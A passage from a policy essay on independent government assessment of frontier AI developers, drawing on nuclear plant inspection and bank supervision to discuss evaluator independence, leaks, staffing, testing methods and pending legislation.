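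The later investigation at OpenAI was supposed to last two days but took six, because the evaluators had more questions and asked for a fuller set of transcripts. They could not question the model involved. Both trials show that outsiders can find things quickly when a company gives them access, but neither lasted long enough to show whether evaluators would stay independent.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, with at least two at each. Federal rules give them the same access as regular plant employees and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors work for the commission, which moves them to other plants after some years and publishes their findings.

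Inspectors stationed on site can still fail to recognise what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The US Government Accountability Office (2004) found that inspectors had known about signs of the leak but had not understood their importance. Frontier AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake, because nobody yet knows all the warning signs of a dangerous model.

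Bank supervision shows how inspectors can become too close to the people they inspect. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failings. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks, looked for consensus and feared contradicting their superiors. One employee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

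The New York Fed then hired more specialist examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. Segarra concluded that the bank lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and a senior colleague pressed her to change this finding. The Fed fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life used in reports in 2014. The Fed denied that it had fired her because of her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit before trial. The recordings are still strong evidence of how cautiously some examiners dealt with the bank.

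Goldman Sachs did not pay Segarra or choose her, so financial independence was not enough. Bank examiners depend on the people they question for information, and see them every day. They also work largely in secret, so outsiders can't easily notice when they yield to the bank. An outside evaluator stationed at an AI company would face all these pressures, and might also hope to be hired there one day.

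*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends several ways to keep embedded evaluators independent of the developer. Their employer can move them between companies, ask colleagues who work elsewhere to review their findings, and require a break before they join a developer. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Public quarterly reports would reveal if a team never found anything wrong. A government should also keep running its own tests outside the company, so that it can notice if the embedded team's findings begin to follow the developer's account too closely.

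### Leaks, skills, delay and mistakes

Developers worry that more outsiders will mean more leaks. An evaluator on site will overhear conversations and see research unrelated to the assessment. Companies can limit this with supervised rooms, company laptops and rules against taking copies away. Patent lawyers already inspect the source code of their clients' rivals under similar controls. Working on site can be safer than testing over the internet, where thieves could steal a tester's login details. An evaluator who has to wait a year before joining a competitor may also be a smaller risk than an employee who can join one immediately.

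Legal exposure is harder to remove. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer could be ordered to hand over an evaluator's findings in the same way. Some developers might refuse to be assessed for this reason, which is an argument for making assessments compulsory for all of them.

The shortage of skilled people is a more serious obstacle. Evaluators and developers come from the same small pool, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that they often share ideas about risk. Longer breaks between jobs would protect independence but make recruitment harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded centre that could recruit from the same pool as industry. That would ease the shortage but bring in the same ideas about risk. Governments can widen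 the pool by hiring statisticians, security testers, biologists and accident investigators, who can find faults in a test or a record without knowing how to train a frontier model.

Outside assessment does not have to add much delay. An embedded team could learn of a new Heron the day it entered use and test it alongside the company, instead of waiting for a quarterly summary. Company staff would still have to arrange access and answer questions, and some tests would compete for the same chips.

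The government also does not have to repeat all of the developer's work. Suppose the company has run 200 tests on Heron and 20 of the results are wrong. If officials repeat 20 tests chosen at random, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong result, with a tenth of the effort. They can spend the rest of their time on questions the developer did not ask. These new questions matter more than the repeated tests, because repeating tests will not reveal a flaw in how everyone designs them.

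Government testers will make mistakes too. UK AISI gave models too much access in one test and let agents reach real people in another. A wrong verdict would do more damage under Amodei's plan, because a government that could block training might stop a harmless project for months. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company dispute a finding before a second panel of experts and leave the legal consequences to regulators and courts. They also suggest checking testers' accuracy by slipping cases with known answers into their ordinary work, as forensic laboratories sometimes do. If a team missed a fault planted in a model, officials would know to trust the team's favourable reports less.

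The risk of mistakes is a reason to gather evidence from several sources rather than rely on the developer. When a company and a government team make different mistakes, their findings will sometimes disagree, and someone can investigate why.

### What governments can do now

A government does not need new powers to write its own tests, keep the questions secret, buy public models anonymously or practise testing on downloaded ones. It can publish its methods, refuse to treat missing evidence as reassuring, and ask victims of AI incidents for their records. As a customer, it can also make audits a condition of public contracts, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, particularly for models used in defence and health. Developers that have promised to host evaluators could agree to let those evaluators share full findings with officials. These steps mostly need money and staff, and they would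 give a government a good independent understanding of the models on sale.

Separation from developers is harder for private models. Where existing laws don't cover these models, officials need legislation to guarantee that they are told about internal models, that a developer cannot withdraw their access, and that the companies supplying its chips and data centres provide records. They also need legislation to make every developer pay into a fund, accept an assigned assessor and obey an arbitrator. Britain's trouble getting access in September suggests that a national law would work best in the country where the developer trains its models.

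Few American laws go this far. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state approve verification organisations but does not require any developer to use one. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require organisations licensed through the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months. Illinois has made audits compulsory, but they do not begin for more than a year.

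If legislators could agree on only one new duty for developers, prompt notice of powerful internal models would be a sensible choice. Officials can't test a model they don't know exists, and a short notice would take a developer very little effort. Because the government would be relying on the developer to report, it would also need computing records, whistleblowers and people inside the company to find out when a developer had failed to give notice.
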